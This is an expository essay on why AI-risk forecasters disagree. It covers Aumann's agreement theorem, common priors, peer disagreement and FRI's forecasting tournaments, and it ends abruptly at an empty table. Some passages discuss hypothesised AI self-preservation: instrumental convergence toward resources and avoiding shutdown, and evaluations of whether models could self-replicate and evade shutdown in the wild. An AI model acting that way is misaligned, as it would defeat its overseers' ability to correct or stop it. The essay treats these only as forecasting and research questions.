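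The proof tracks the average, over all states, of the square of a person's forecast. Better-informed forecasts are more spread out, so this average rises as people learn. As long as the probability that the two people's forecasts differ by more than ε is at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average can never exceed 1, because forecasts are between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

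Agreement within one percentage point with 95% probability means setting ε to 0.01 and δ to 0.05, which gives a bound of 200,000 messages. Aaronson's version for larger groups multiplies this by the number of people, giving on the order of 34 million messages for the XPT's 169 participants. The XPT also had dozens of questions, and *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (2025) treats agreement on many objectives at once. It proves that a large amount of communication becomes unavoidable when there are enough objectives or participants.

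These are upper limits, and a real conversation might need far fewer messages. Aaronson constructed cases in which the number of messages needed when people announce their forecasts grows almost as fast as 1/ε², even though two well-designed messages would have been enough. The limit is smaller for an event that both people initially consider unlikely. If their common prior for an AI catastrophe is 1%, the average squared forecast can rise only from 0.0001 to 0.01, and the same argument gives a limit of about 2,000 messages.

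The more serious problem is that the guarantee means very little for rare events. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a typical skeptic at 0.12% would count as agreeing with someone at 1.1%, although their odds differ by a factor of nine. Requiring agreement within a hundredth of a percentage point raises the general bound to two billion messages.

The 95% is also misleading because it is a probability under the common prior. Suppose that prior gives catastrophe a 1% chance. Before anyone sees evidence, the expected value of each person's later forecast must also be 1%, so the chance that Ana's evidence takes her to 25% or more is at most 4%. Aaronson's bound allows the dialogue to fail to produce agreement in 5% of cases, so Ana could finish at 25% and Ben at 0.1% without contradicting it. Cases like the 2023 disagreement can all be among those exceptions.

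Ordinary people could not carry out the calculations anyway. Aaronson also gave a method for reasoners with limited computing power to imitate ideal Bayesians, but its running time grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is about 8 × 10¹⁵ with the values above.

Economist Robin Hanson proved that people in such a dialogue cannot predict the direction of their next disagreement. If Ana has just told Ben that her forecast is 25%, she should expect his next forecast to be 25% on average, though it might be higher or lower. In real arguments, people usually expect the other side to stay roughly where it was. The model therefore does not describe an AI expert in the XPT who could foresee that the superforecasters would still give a lower risk after reading the arguments.

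### Did the forecasters have common knowledge?

The tournaments came close to making forecasts common knowledge, because participants could see one another's numbers and reasons. But common knowledge in the strict sense fails if there is any doubt about whether someone has read a message, and the XPT's slow feedback and heavy dropout made such doubt possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* suggests approximate versions as more plausible models for such cases.

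In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proved a version of Aumann's theorem that allows some doubt about the forecasts. It assumes that everyone gives at least probability p to the forecasts being what they appear to be, everyone gives at least probability p to everyone doing so, and so on. If two people share a prior, their forecasts can then differ by at most 2(1 − p). *Agreeing to agree* (Lehrer and Samet, 2011) lists this result among the extensions of Aumann's theorem. The proof resembles Aumann's, but replaces M with a set of states that people are slightly unsure of. Each person's posterior is within 1 − p of the event's probability given that set, so the two posteriors are within 2(1 − p) of each other.

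If the 2023 participants were 95% sure of one another's forecasts in this sense, the theorem allows a gap of at most 10 percentage points. A gap between 25% and 0.1% would require p to be below about 88%. That is hard to believe of people who spent 50 to 100 hours on the project, so imperfect common knowledge cannot explain the gap by itself. In the XPT, the experts' median of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are only 2.6 points apart, which the theorem allows even if p is as high as 98.7%. A small doubt could in principle account for that whole gap, because a bound in percentage points is loose when both forecasts are near zero.

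Publishing only a summary of the group's forecasts can also be enough for agreement. Bonanno and Nehring cite a 1986 result by Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page that people with a common prior must all have the same forecast if the mean of their forecasts is common knowledge. The result requires a summary that rises whenever any one person's forecast rises. The median, which FRI usually reports, doesn't meet this requirement because most people can change their forecasts without moving it.

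### Did they report honestly?

Aumann's model assumes that people state their real posteriors and trust others to do the same. In a passage reprinted by Econlib (2015), Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe the theoretical case that honest disagreement is impossible, but acknowledge that Aumann's result needed many strong assumptions. On this view, forecasters who keep disagreeing are probably not reporting what they would believe after looking carefully at the evidence.

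The tournaments gave people some reason to exaggerate, since the XPT paid prizes for persuasion and nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for decades. But only extreme exaggeration could have created the 2023 gap. If both groups privately held the same belief, the one requiring the least distortion overall is about 1.8%, midway between their forecasts on the odds scale. The concerned group would then have overstated the odds by a factor of 18, and the skeptical group would have understated them by the same factor. Some people might do this, but the typical member of both groups probably did not. Many of the most worried people have also chosen careers based on the danger, which is hard to explain if they privately think it is small.

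Betting could test whether forecasters believe their stated probabilities, but not when the catastrophe is human extinction. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% pays a concerned forecaster at 25% $50 if the catastrophe happens and receives $1 if it doesn't. The skeptic expects to gain about $0.95, and the concerned forecaster expects to gain $11.75. If they shared a prior, they couldn't both go on wanting this bet. Lehrer and Samet explain that each person's willingness to bet is evidence for the other, so after enough rounds of offers someone refuses. With human extinction, though, no one would be left to collect the $50. The skeptic would never have to pay for being wrong, so accepting the bet wouldn't show that they believe their forecast.

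### Did they update by Bayes' rule, and know that others did?

Aumann's statement of the theorem mentions only the common prior and common knowledge of the posteriors. The philosopher Harvey Lederman showed that the proof also depends on assumptions that the statement leaves out. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four things that must themselves be common knowledge:

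- which prior is the common one;
- that everyone updates on it by Bayes' rule;
- that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it;
- that nobody has updated on something false.

For each of the four, Lederman built small models in which it fails. In these models, two people have the same prior, know each other's forecasts, update correctly on true evidence, and still disagree. The usual argument for common priors is that people with the same evidence ought to have the same beliefs. Lederman points out that this supports only the claim that rational people share a prior, not that they know they do.

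Suppose that Ana and Ben share a prior, but Ana suspects that Ben started out complacent and Ben suspects that Ana started out alarmist. When Ben says 0.1%, Ana attributes it to complacency and learns nothing about his evidence. Ben likewise attributes her 25% to alarmism and learns nothing about hers. Something like this happened in the XPT, when the superforecaster who dismissed Toby Ord's estimates treated them as information about Ord.

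The theorem still holds under some other departures from ideal reasoning. Bonanno and Nehring report that Samet extended it in 1990 to people who fail to notice what they do not know. So limited self-awareness does not always allow people with a common prior to agree to disagree.

Mistrust can explain only a limited amount of disagreement. It stops forecasters from learning from each other's numbers, but they also exchanged reasons, and a fact one can check is equally informative whoever supplies it. With a common prior, mistrust can therefore preserve only the part of the gap that comes from evidence the two sides failed to share. In 2023 the odds differed by a factor of about 330. If each unshared fact doubled the odds, this gap would require more than eight independent facts, all pointing the same way and all remaining unshared throughout the project, which seems implausible. The XPT's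 eightfold gap needs only three such facts, and an AI researcher's hard-to-convey practical knowledge could well supply them.

Biased reasoning, which Aumann himself raised, is a more powerful explanation. He observed that people who respect each other often disagree strongly, which might count against common priors. But he thought the evidence was inconclusive because people may make systematic errors in calculating their posteriors. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or does not fit their earlier views.

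Overlooking a few facts can produce a large disagreement. Suppose that Ana and Ben start with the same odds of catastrophe and see the same ten facts, five of which double the odds and five of which halve them. Together, the facts should leave the odds unchanged. If Ana overlooks the five reassuring facts, her odds rise by a factor of 32. If Ben overlooks the five worrying ones, his odds fall by a factor of 32. Their odds then differ by a factor of about 1,000. Neither has lied, and each might sincerely think that the other is biased.

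### Did they have a common prior?

A common prior requires more than agreement about how likely a catastrophe was to begin with. In Aumann's model, the prior gives a probability to every complete state of the world, including the evidence people see in it. It therefore also fixes how likely each piece of evidence is if catastrophe is coming and if it isn't. Two people who assign different likelihood ratios to the same fact do not have a common prior, even if their initial odds were identical. Aaronson points out that a common prior rules out many everyday explanations of disagreement, such as weighing evidence differently.

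The forecasters therefore very probably did not satisfy this condition, since the XPT's two groups seem to have interpreted the same evidence differently. Aaronson initially expected that the amount of communication needed to reach agreement might explain why rational people disagree. After finding that it was not a fundamental barrier, he concluded that the common prior assumption should be given up. Lederman's results weaken this inference, since several other assumptions could also be false. But those assumptions concern whether people can learn from each other's probability estimates, and the forecasters here had the arguments as well. Whether reasonable people may have different priors is a separate question.

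Slightly different priors can't explain the larger gap. In *Almost Common Priors* (2013), the game theorist Ziv Hellman defined a measure of how far a group is from having a common prior. If the forecasts are common knowledge, they can differ by at most an amount proportional to this measure. When the measure is zero, the result is Aumann's theorem. As with near-common knowledge, the limit is in probability points. Priors close by Hellman's measure could produce 3% and 0.38%, but not 25% and 0.1%. Those forecasts require priors that are far apart, some failure to reason as the model assumes, or both.

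However, no single failure has to be extreme, because the effects of several failures multiply on the odds scale. Suppose a concerned forecaster's initial odds are five times a skeptic's. The concerned forecaster also knows three facts that the skeptic doesn't, each of which doubles the odds, so the gap grows by a factor of eight. Both have seen three more facts, but the concerned forecaster's likelihood ratio for each is twice the skeptic's, which multiplies the gap by eight again. Their odds now differ by a factor of 320, nearly the whole gap of 2023. For a typical pair of forecasters, some of these differences would point in opposite directions and partly cancel. But the organizers of the 2023 project chose people because their forecasts were unusually high or low, which made them more likely to find people for whom the differences all pointed the same way.

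## Whether reasonable people may start from different priors

Sufficiently different priors could produce the whole gap of 2023. If reasonable people may hold such priors, a concerned forecaster at 25% and a skeptic at 0.1% could both be reasoning well. If not, at least one has made a mistake, even if nobody can identify it.

### The case for a single prior

The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1960s that rational people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Game theorists call this the Harsanyi doctrine, or the common prior assumption. Its best-known defense is Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). Aumann asked why economists let people differ in their tastes but rarely in their probabilities. He answered that people ask experts for probabilities and criticize one another for wishful thinking, but nobody can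 have "unbiased" tastes or sensibly ask an expert what to like. In his view, people who have always received exactly the same information have "no rational basis" for different probabilities.

Aumann counted experience, upbringing and even genetic makeup as information. On this reading, two forecasters who have studied the same reports still have different information, so their disagreement does not refute the doctrine that rational people share a common prior. But if one forecaster's cautious temperament is information about the world, so is the other's cheerful one, and each has to take both into account.

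The economist Stephen Morris (1995) questioned whether rationality requires people to share a prior. Economists usually call beliefs rational if they are consistent with one another and change by Bayes' rule, and many different priors pass that test. According to *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin 2016), a survey of the debate, Morris objects that most defenses of the common prior assumption are pragmatic. Economists worry, for example, that they could explain anything if they let priors vary, but the same is true of tastes, which they routinely let vary.

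In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, the economist Faruk Gul (1998) asked what a prior is. If it is a belief people actually held before their information diverged, then the claim that everyone started with the same prior is a claim about history, and Bayesian theory gives no reason to believe it. If it is only a mathematical device for describing what people believe now, it is unclear what it would mean for people to share one. The second case applies to AI forecasters, since none of them had a probability of AI catastrophe before they knew anything about machines or history.

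Aumann replied that the earlier moment could be hypothetical. He proved that a common prior exists whenever people with the same information always have the same probabilities and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Hédoin objects that the first condition just restates the common prior assumption, and this seems right. The theorem shows that the doctrine is coherent but gives a doubter no reason to accept it.

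### Testing for a common prior with bets

Gul's question has a partial answer, because we can tell from people's present beliefs whether they could have come from one prior. A common prior exists exactly when there is no bet for which it is always common knowledge that everyone expects to win. Morris and Yossi Feinberg each proved this result, and Samet (1998) later gave a short proof in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*.

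1. Each person could have received various bodies of evidence, and each body of evidence leads to a particular set of probabilities for the states of the world.
2. A person's possible priors are all the weighted averages of these sets of probabilities, with the weights standing for how likely each body of evidence was.
3. A common prior is a point that lies in both Ana's collection of possible priors and Ben's.
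4. If the collections have no point in common, a flat surface can be drawn between them. The equation of that surface assigns a number to each state, which can be read as the dollars that Ben pays Ana in that state (or Ana pays Ben, if it is negative).
5. Ana's collection is on the side where the average payment is positive and Ben's is on the side where it is negative, so both expect to gain, whatever evidence they have received.

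If Ana and Ben share a prior, Ana's average gain under that prior from any bet between them equals Ben's average loss, so no bet can always look good to both.

The test also detects differences in how people interpret evidence. In an example from Morris (2009), *Trade and Information*, Alice and Bob agree that two states are equally likely. Alice then uses a signal to predict the state. She thinks the signal is correct three times out of four, and Bob thinks it is correct two times out of three. Bob pays her $24 if she is right, and she pays him $60 if she is wrong. Alice expects to gain ¾ × 24 − ¼ × 60 = $3, and Bob expects to gain ⅓ × 60 − ⅔ × 24 = $4. So they fail the test for a common prior, even though they started with the same odds on the states.

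The theorem needs extra assumptions when there are infinitely many states. Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, prove a version for the general case, using bets on which nobody ever expects to lose and somebody sometimes expects to gain. They find that in some infinite models, no single probability distribution can represent the consistency of people's beliefs. A model of AI forecasts can use a finite list of outcomes, so the simpler theorem is enough here. But we can use it only to detect different priors, not to judge whether they are reasonable.

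### Bets on extinction

Nobody could collect on a bet after extinction, so the forecasters could use a loan instead, in which the skeptic pays now and the concerned forecaster repays with interest if humanity survives. The concerned forecaster should accept a higher interest rate because they might never have to repay. But over about 75 years, a 25% chance of extinction justifies only about 0.4 percentage points of extra interest a year. The risk that one of them dies or defaults matters far more, so we could infer almost nothing about their extinction forecasts from the rate they agreed on. The loan is a better test of forecasts of imminent disaster. Someone who gave extinction a 70% chance within three years should be willing to pay almost 50 percentage points of extra interest a year.

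A proxy bet is a bet on something that people will live to observe. One candidate is explosive economic growth before 2100, to which the XPT's experts gave 25% and its superforecasters 2% to 3%. At any price between $3 and $25, the experts should want to buy a ticket that pays $100 if such growth happens, and the superforecasters should want to sell it. If both sides still want to trade after discussing their reasons, that is evidence that their priors differ.

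Failing to find a proxy bet is much weaker evidence that priors are the same. Suppose Ana and Ben both give a 50% chance of a deadly AI accident by 2035. Ana puts the risk of extinction at 40% if the accident happens and 10% if it doesn't, which averages to 25%. Ben's figures are 0.15% and 0.05%, which average to 0.1%. Because they agree on the accident's probability, no bet on it would appeal to both of them. They disagree only about how likely extinction is in each case, and no bet on that can be settled.

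### Where priors come from

Even if people can hold different priors without contradicting themselves, their beliefs about where those priors came from may make it irrational to do so. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) gives the example of a person who is sure that fleas sing and then learns that an experimenter altered their brain to produce odd beliefs. It would be irrational for that person to go on believing that fleas sing. Hanson thinks it may be just as irrational for a woman to be more optimistic than her sister merely because she inherited a different gene.

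Hanson's formal argument introduces a "pre-prior", which is what a person would believe before learning which prior each person was assigned. People may have different pre-priors. The only requirement, called pre-rationality, is that updating a person's pre-prior on who was assigned which prior yields that person's actual prior.

Suppose Ana's prior gives AI catastrophe a 25% chance and Ben's gives it 0.1%. Pre-rationality puts two conditions on Ana's pre-prior q:

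q(catastrophe, given that Ana has the 25% prior and Ben has the 0.1% prior) = 25%

q(catastrophe, given that Ana has the 0.1% prior and Ben has the 25% prior) = 0.1%

If Ana thinks that swapping their priors would not have changed the danger from AI, the two left-hand sides are equal but the right-hand sides are not, so she contradicts herself. To keep her prior, she has to believe that AI would be 250 times less likely to cause a catastrophe in a world where she had the lower prior. She must also believe that Ben's prior adds no information about AI once she knows her own. Ben must hold the corresponding beliefs about his own prior to keep it.

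Ana could believe this if something made her prior, but not Ben's, depend on the real danger. According to Hanson, ordinary accounts of genes and upbringing include no such mechanism, because they apply to everyone in the same way.

The forecasters' situation is less symmetrical than that of the two sisters. Superforecasters were selected for good judgment, at least on short-run questions, and AI experts have worked with the systems they are judging. Hanson would count both advantages as information that each side can learn about the other, not as grounds for different priors. But some AI experts chose their field because they were already worried about AI. If they would have been just as worried had AI been safe, their original worry is not evidence of danger.

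Someone could reject pre-rationality because nobody ever had beliefs before having a prior. Hanson accepts that these beliefs are counterfactual and lets people use what they have since learned about how priors arise. But a person's view of that process also depends on a prior, so Ana can still insist that her temperament tracks the truth. The argument makes this claim explicit but does not disprove it. It also does not determine which prior two people should share if they accept that their origins were symmetrical. They could settle on 25%, 0.1% or anything in between.

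### Whether lasting disagreement is honest

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) conclude that most lasting disagreement is dishonest. They mean that it arises mainly because people break the standards of rationality they profess and apply to others, not that people lie.

One proposed standard forbids self-favoring priors, with which people assume, without evidence, that they reason better than others. People readily condemn this assumption in a judge who hears a case in which he has an interest, or in a manager who overrules better-qualified staff. Yet 94% of university professors in one survey thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. If everyone has such a prior, any accidental difference of opinion can last indefinitely, because each person discounts the other's view.

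Cowen and Hanson also estimate how many people escape this habit. If one academic in 10,000 did, and two million academics each had a thousand long conversations, about ten pairs should have stopped having such disagreements. They know of none. This is weak evidence, because nobody has looked systematically, and two people who agree attract little notice.

If self-favoring priors cause most disagreement, forecasters should disagree less when they are paid for accuracy, because overrating their own judgment then costs them money. The XPT's results fit this prediction only partly. Its two groups scored almost the same on short-run questions, which carried accuracy payments, and differed eightfold on the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, where their own forecasts carried no such payments. But they agreed about extinction from natural causes by 2100, where their own forecasts were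 also unpaid. The geological record, which informs forecasts of natural extinction but has no counterpart for AI, explains this pattern better than money does.

Paying forecasters for accuracy would have had little effect on the AI forecasts, even if it had been possible. Suppose a tournament deducts $1,000 times the Brier score from a forecaster's prize. A forecaster who believes 3% but reports 0.38% loses, on average, an extra $1,000 × (0.03 − 0.0038)², or 69 cents, which is too little to justify reexamining a prior. One who believes 25% but reports 0.1% loses an extra $62 on average.

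Still, one part of Cowen and Hanson's diagnosis seems to fit. In their example, John and Mary see a car speed away, and Mary has much better eyesight. Both should give more weight to what Mary saw. The XPT's participants likewise knew that one group had forecasting records and the other had subject knowledge. If they had agreed on the value of each, they would have weighted the two groups' views in the same way and moved closer together. They barely moved, so each side seems to have valued its own qualification more highly. That might reflect a self-favoring prior, or an honest disagreement over the hard question of whether skill at short-run forecasting carries over to 2100.

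### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers have discussed the same problem without using priors. They ask what to do when an "epistemic peer", someone equally well informed and equally good at reasoning, reaches a different conclusion. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each share is $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely.

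Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) turns this into a rule. Before thinking about the disputed question, Ana estimates her chance of being right if she and Ben disagree about it. Once they do disagree, her confidence that she is right should equal that estimate. If she regarded Ben as a peer, she should give his view the same weight as her own.

Thomas Kelly's *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) takes the other side, arguing that if Ana has judged the evidence correctly and Ben has not, his mistake is no reason for her to abandon her judgment. Kelly softened this position in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), where a peer's opinion counts as evidence but must be weighed with the original evidence. Splitting the difference can go badly wrong when it ignores that evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% probability, but Ana and Ben misread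 it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they settle on 80%, their agreement does not make that number any more reasonable. Christensen's side replies that Ana cannot follow Kelly's advice just by trying, because people who have misread the evidence feel as though they have read it correctly.

Splitting the difference is easiest to defend when a peer is easy to recognize, as in the restaurant case. Elga points out that people in moral and political disputes disagree about so many related matters that they do not regard each other as peers. The same is true of AI. An expert who thinks superforecasters are also wrong about economic growth and automation has a reason, from the expert's own point of view, to discount their view of extinction, and a superforecaster can discount the expert's view for the same reason. If both set aside everything connected with AI, they have little left to compare except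 their general records, which were nearly equal on the XPT's short-run questions. Equal weight would then be hard to avoid, but it still would not produce a single answer. Averaging probabilities of 25% and 0.1% gives 12.55%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 1.8%.

The underlying question is whether a body of evidence supports exactly one probability. Harsanyi thought it did, and proposed principles such as simplicity to identify that probability. If he was right, at least one of Ana and Ben has misjudged the evidence. Roger White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) defends a similar view. White argues that if the evidence allowed both belief and disbelief, a person might as well take a pill that produces one of them at random. Miriam Schoenfield replied in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that people have different standards for weighing evidence, and that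 someone who thinks their own standards lead to the truth has a reason to prefer them to a pill. Hanson says people with different priors must believe something similar about themselves, but he finds that belief implausible, while Schoenfield finds it acceptable.

Even if reasonable people may use different standards, some patterns of disagreement are still unreasonable. Dorst notes in *Rational Polarization* that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, it is irrational for people to drift apart in ways they can predict, whatever standards they use. On those assumptions, a skeptic who expects six months of debate to lower their forecast should either lower it now or stop expecting the change.

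### Choosing what to compare AI with

Because an AI catastrophe has no precedents, forecasters have to decide which other events it resembles, and their choice can largely determine their priors.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a class of past cases into a probability. It assumes that, before anyone looks at the record, every underlying rate of disaster from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If k of n past cases ended in disaster, the probability of disaster in the next case is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

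Suppose a skeptic compares AI with 100 major technologies, such as printing, steam power and electricity, none of which killed a tenth of humanity. The rule gives 1/102, or about 1%. If the skeptic counts more finely and lists 1,000 technologies, it gives 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. Nothing about the world has changed, yet the prior is ten times smaller. (A list of past technologies is also bound to look safe in one respect, since nobody would be here to write it if one of them had caused human extinction.)

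Suppose a concerned forecaster instead compares AI with encounters between a more capable species and its less capable relatives. Four species that once shared the planet with modern humans died out: Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small human species of Flores and Luzon. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans survive. Four disasters in eight cases give (4 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 50%. This list is as open to challenge as the skeptic's, because scientists dispute how far modern humans caused the four extinctions, and adding other animals would change the figure.

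Most people would give both comparisons some weight. The table shows the resulting prior for different weights on the species comparison, with the remaining weight on the technology comparison.

| Weight on species | With 100 technologies | With 1,000 technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 25.5% | 25.0% |

These invented classes can reproduce the skeptics' 0.1%, the concerned group's 25%, and roughly the XPT experts' 3%. The number of technologies greatly affects the estimate when species get no weight, but barely affects it when they get half. The estimate depends most on the weight, which past cases can't determine because choosing it means judging which past cases are relevant.

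Hanson's argument applies to this choice. An economist may think first of past technologies and a biologist of species, and each can see that they would probably have started with the other comparison if they had the other's training. That makes it hard to justify giving either comparison no weight. If the skeptic with 1,000 technologies allows a 5% chance that species are the better guide, the prior rises from 0.1% to 2.6%. If the concerned forecaster cuts the weight on species from 50% to 5%, the prior falls from 25% to about 3%. But Hanson's argument doesn't require either of them to choose 5%. If the skeptic chose 1% and the concerned forecaster chose 30%, their priors would still be about 0.6% and 15%.

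## Finding where the two sides part

To find where the two sides disagree, FRI followed up the XPT in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that most of the disagreement concerned things the participants did not expect to learn by 2030.

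### Who took part

FRI recruited 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the XPT. They had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and their written reasoning had impressed FRI's researchers or other participants. To find the concerned group, FRI asked staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, to recommend people, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. It wanted people who would probably forecast more than 10% and could explain why.

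FRI picked people because they disagreed, so neither median describes AI experts or superforecasters in general. The concerned group may also represent one school of thought, which the funder's staff knew and respected. And with 11 people on each side, replacing one member could have moved the concerned group's starting median from 25% to 23% or 30%.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This included extinction and any collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the participants made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with a member of the other side, and FRI moderated about 35 of these calls. FRI also gave the skeptics a reading list on AI risk, and most of them attended three question sessions with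 specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

The median skeptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31. Karger later recalled 50 to 100 hours per person, which fits the skeptics better than the concerned group.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
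| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The debate caused little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six cited the public and political reaction to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. The skeptics' median forecast rose while their mean fell. The two groups' final forecasts nearly overlapped, with the most worried skeptic at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%.

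Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: poor engagement between the sides, different expectations up to 2030, different expectations after that, and different worldviews that go beyond AI.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

After the XPT, critics such as the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that the superforecasters had not had time to absorb the arguments for AI risk. The 2023 project gave them that time. In a closing survey, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' answers mostly matched. Both groups said, for example, that skeptics think killing everyone is very hard, and that concerned people think nobody knows how to align an AI system's goals with human ones.

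Each group's account of the other's position had a gap. The concerned group's first argument was that many things must go right for humanity to survive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out that the skeptics' account of the concerned position left this out. The skeptics argued that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. The concerned group's account of the skeptics has no heading for this argument, although a couple of its members mentioned how slowly businesses adopt new technology.

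Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement as the cause of the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right. The project is a good test of whether well-briefed skeptics would be persuaded, and they were not. It is a weaker test for the concerned participants, who did less than half the work and had no reading list from the other side.

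Among AI experts at large, unfamiliarity may matter more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. One question concerned instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. This idea is central to many arguments for AI risk, yet 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which does not fit the detailed results, where 37% knew at least a little.)

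Field found that experts' beliefs fall into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others see AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive for self-preservation. The experts least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining the basics.

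That remedy assumes that learning the concepts makes people worry, but worried people may instead be more likely to read up on the subject. The survey can't distinguish the two explanations, and only about a tenth of those invited replied. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship program to which Field belonged. The 2023 skeptics are a small but more direct test. They learned the arguments, and their median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Explaining the basics might still change the views of experts who have never thought about the question.

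### Measuring what a question is worth

If the two sides differed mainly about the next few years, events up to 2030 should bring their views closer. The participants and moderators thought of about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one with a deadline around 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four.

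U is the existential catastrophe, and C is the event that a crux asks about. Each participant gave a probability for U, a probability for C, and a probability for U if C happens. These three numbers determine the probability of U if C does not happen.

The value of information (VOI) measures how much a person expects the answer to a crux to change their forecast. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a yes-or-no event is

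KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is a forecaster's expected gain in log score from moving from q to p, if p is the right probability. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. The VOI averages this gain over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U given not C), P(U)).

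*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) proves that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old forecast and the new one equals the value of the information to some decision-maker, whereas no distance between the two forecasts does.

A question would have the highest possible VOI if its answer settled the main question, U. That maximum is −P(U) log P(U) − P(not U) log P(not U), and FRI also expressed each crux's VOI as a percentage of it. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scale with two forecasters, each of whom gives a different crux a 20% chance. The last three rows follow from the formulas, with base-10 logarithms.

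| | Concerned forecaster | Skeptical forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 25% | 1% |
| Forecast if the crux happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Largest possible VOI | 0.244 | 0.024 |
| Share of the largest possible | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The concerned forecaster's crux would be good news, while the skeptic's would be bad news. The concerned forecaster expects to learn more in absolute terms, but the skeptic starts with less uncertainty and expects to resolve a larger share of it. These percentages are typical of the best questions the project found. When FRI identified each participant's most informative question, the median share of uncertainty it was expected to resolve was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics.

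In both columns, the present forecast is the average of the two possible future forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. For the concerned forecaster, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. During the project, one skeptic realized that their forecast did not meet this condition. Without being asked, they estimated a 50% chance that they would change it within seven years, almost certainly upward, so they immediately raised it tenfold.

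Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they thought a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The formula only partly reflects this view, because it still counts the second rise as almost nine times as informative as the first.

The value of discrimination (VOD) concerns two people. It is the amount by which they expect a crux to reduce their disagreement. FRI defined the disagreement between forecasts a and b as KL(a, b) + KL(b, a), which simplifies to

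disagreement = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b).

The disagreement between two people is the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the logarithm of their odds ratio. The VOD of a crux is their disagreement now minus their expected disagreement after the crux resolves. To get one probability for the crux, FRI took the geometric mean of the two people's odds. A positive VOD marks a convergent crux, and a negative one marks a divergent crux, whose resolution is expected to move the two further apart.

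In the report's example, Alice puts the chance of AI doom at 60% whether or not developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Bob puts it at 1%, but would go to 60% if they build AGI and to 0.4% if they don't. Alice is 99% sure that AGI will be built and Bob only 1%, so their combined probability is 50%. Their disagreement is 1.28 now, and would be zero with AGI and about 1.5 without it. The expected disagreement is therefore about 0.77, and the VOD, which is the expected drop in disagreement, is about 0.5. Whether developers build AGI is an excellent crux, since finding out should remove about 40% of the disagreement.

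### The best shared crux

No real question came close to that. The best one was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can do three things: devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, then named ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. FRI paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, and for 49 of the 121 pairs, one of the two versions of this question was the most convergent crux. The next-best question ranked first for only seven.

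In the pair with the median result, the report calls the skeptic Blake and the concerned forecaster Yael. Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%, which combine to 22.2%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
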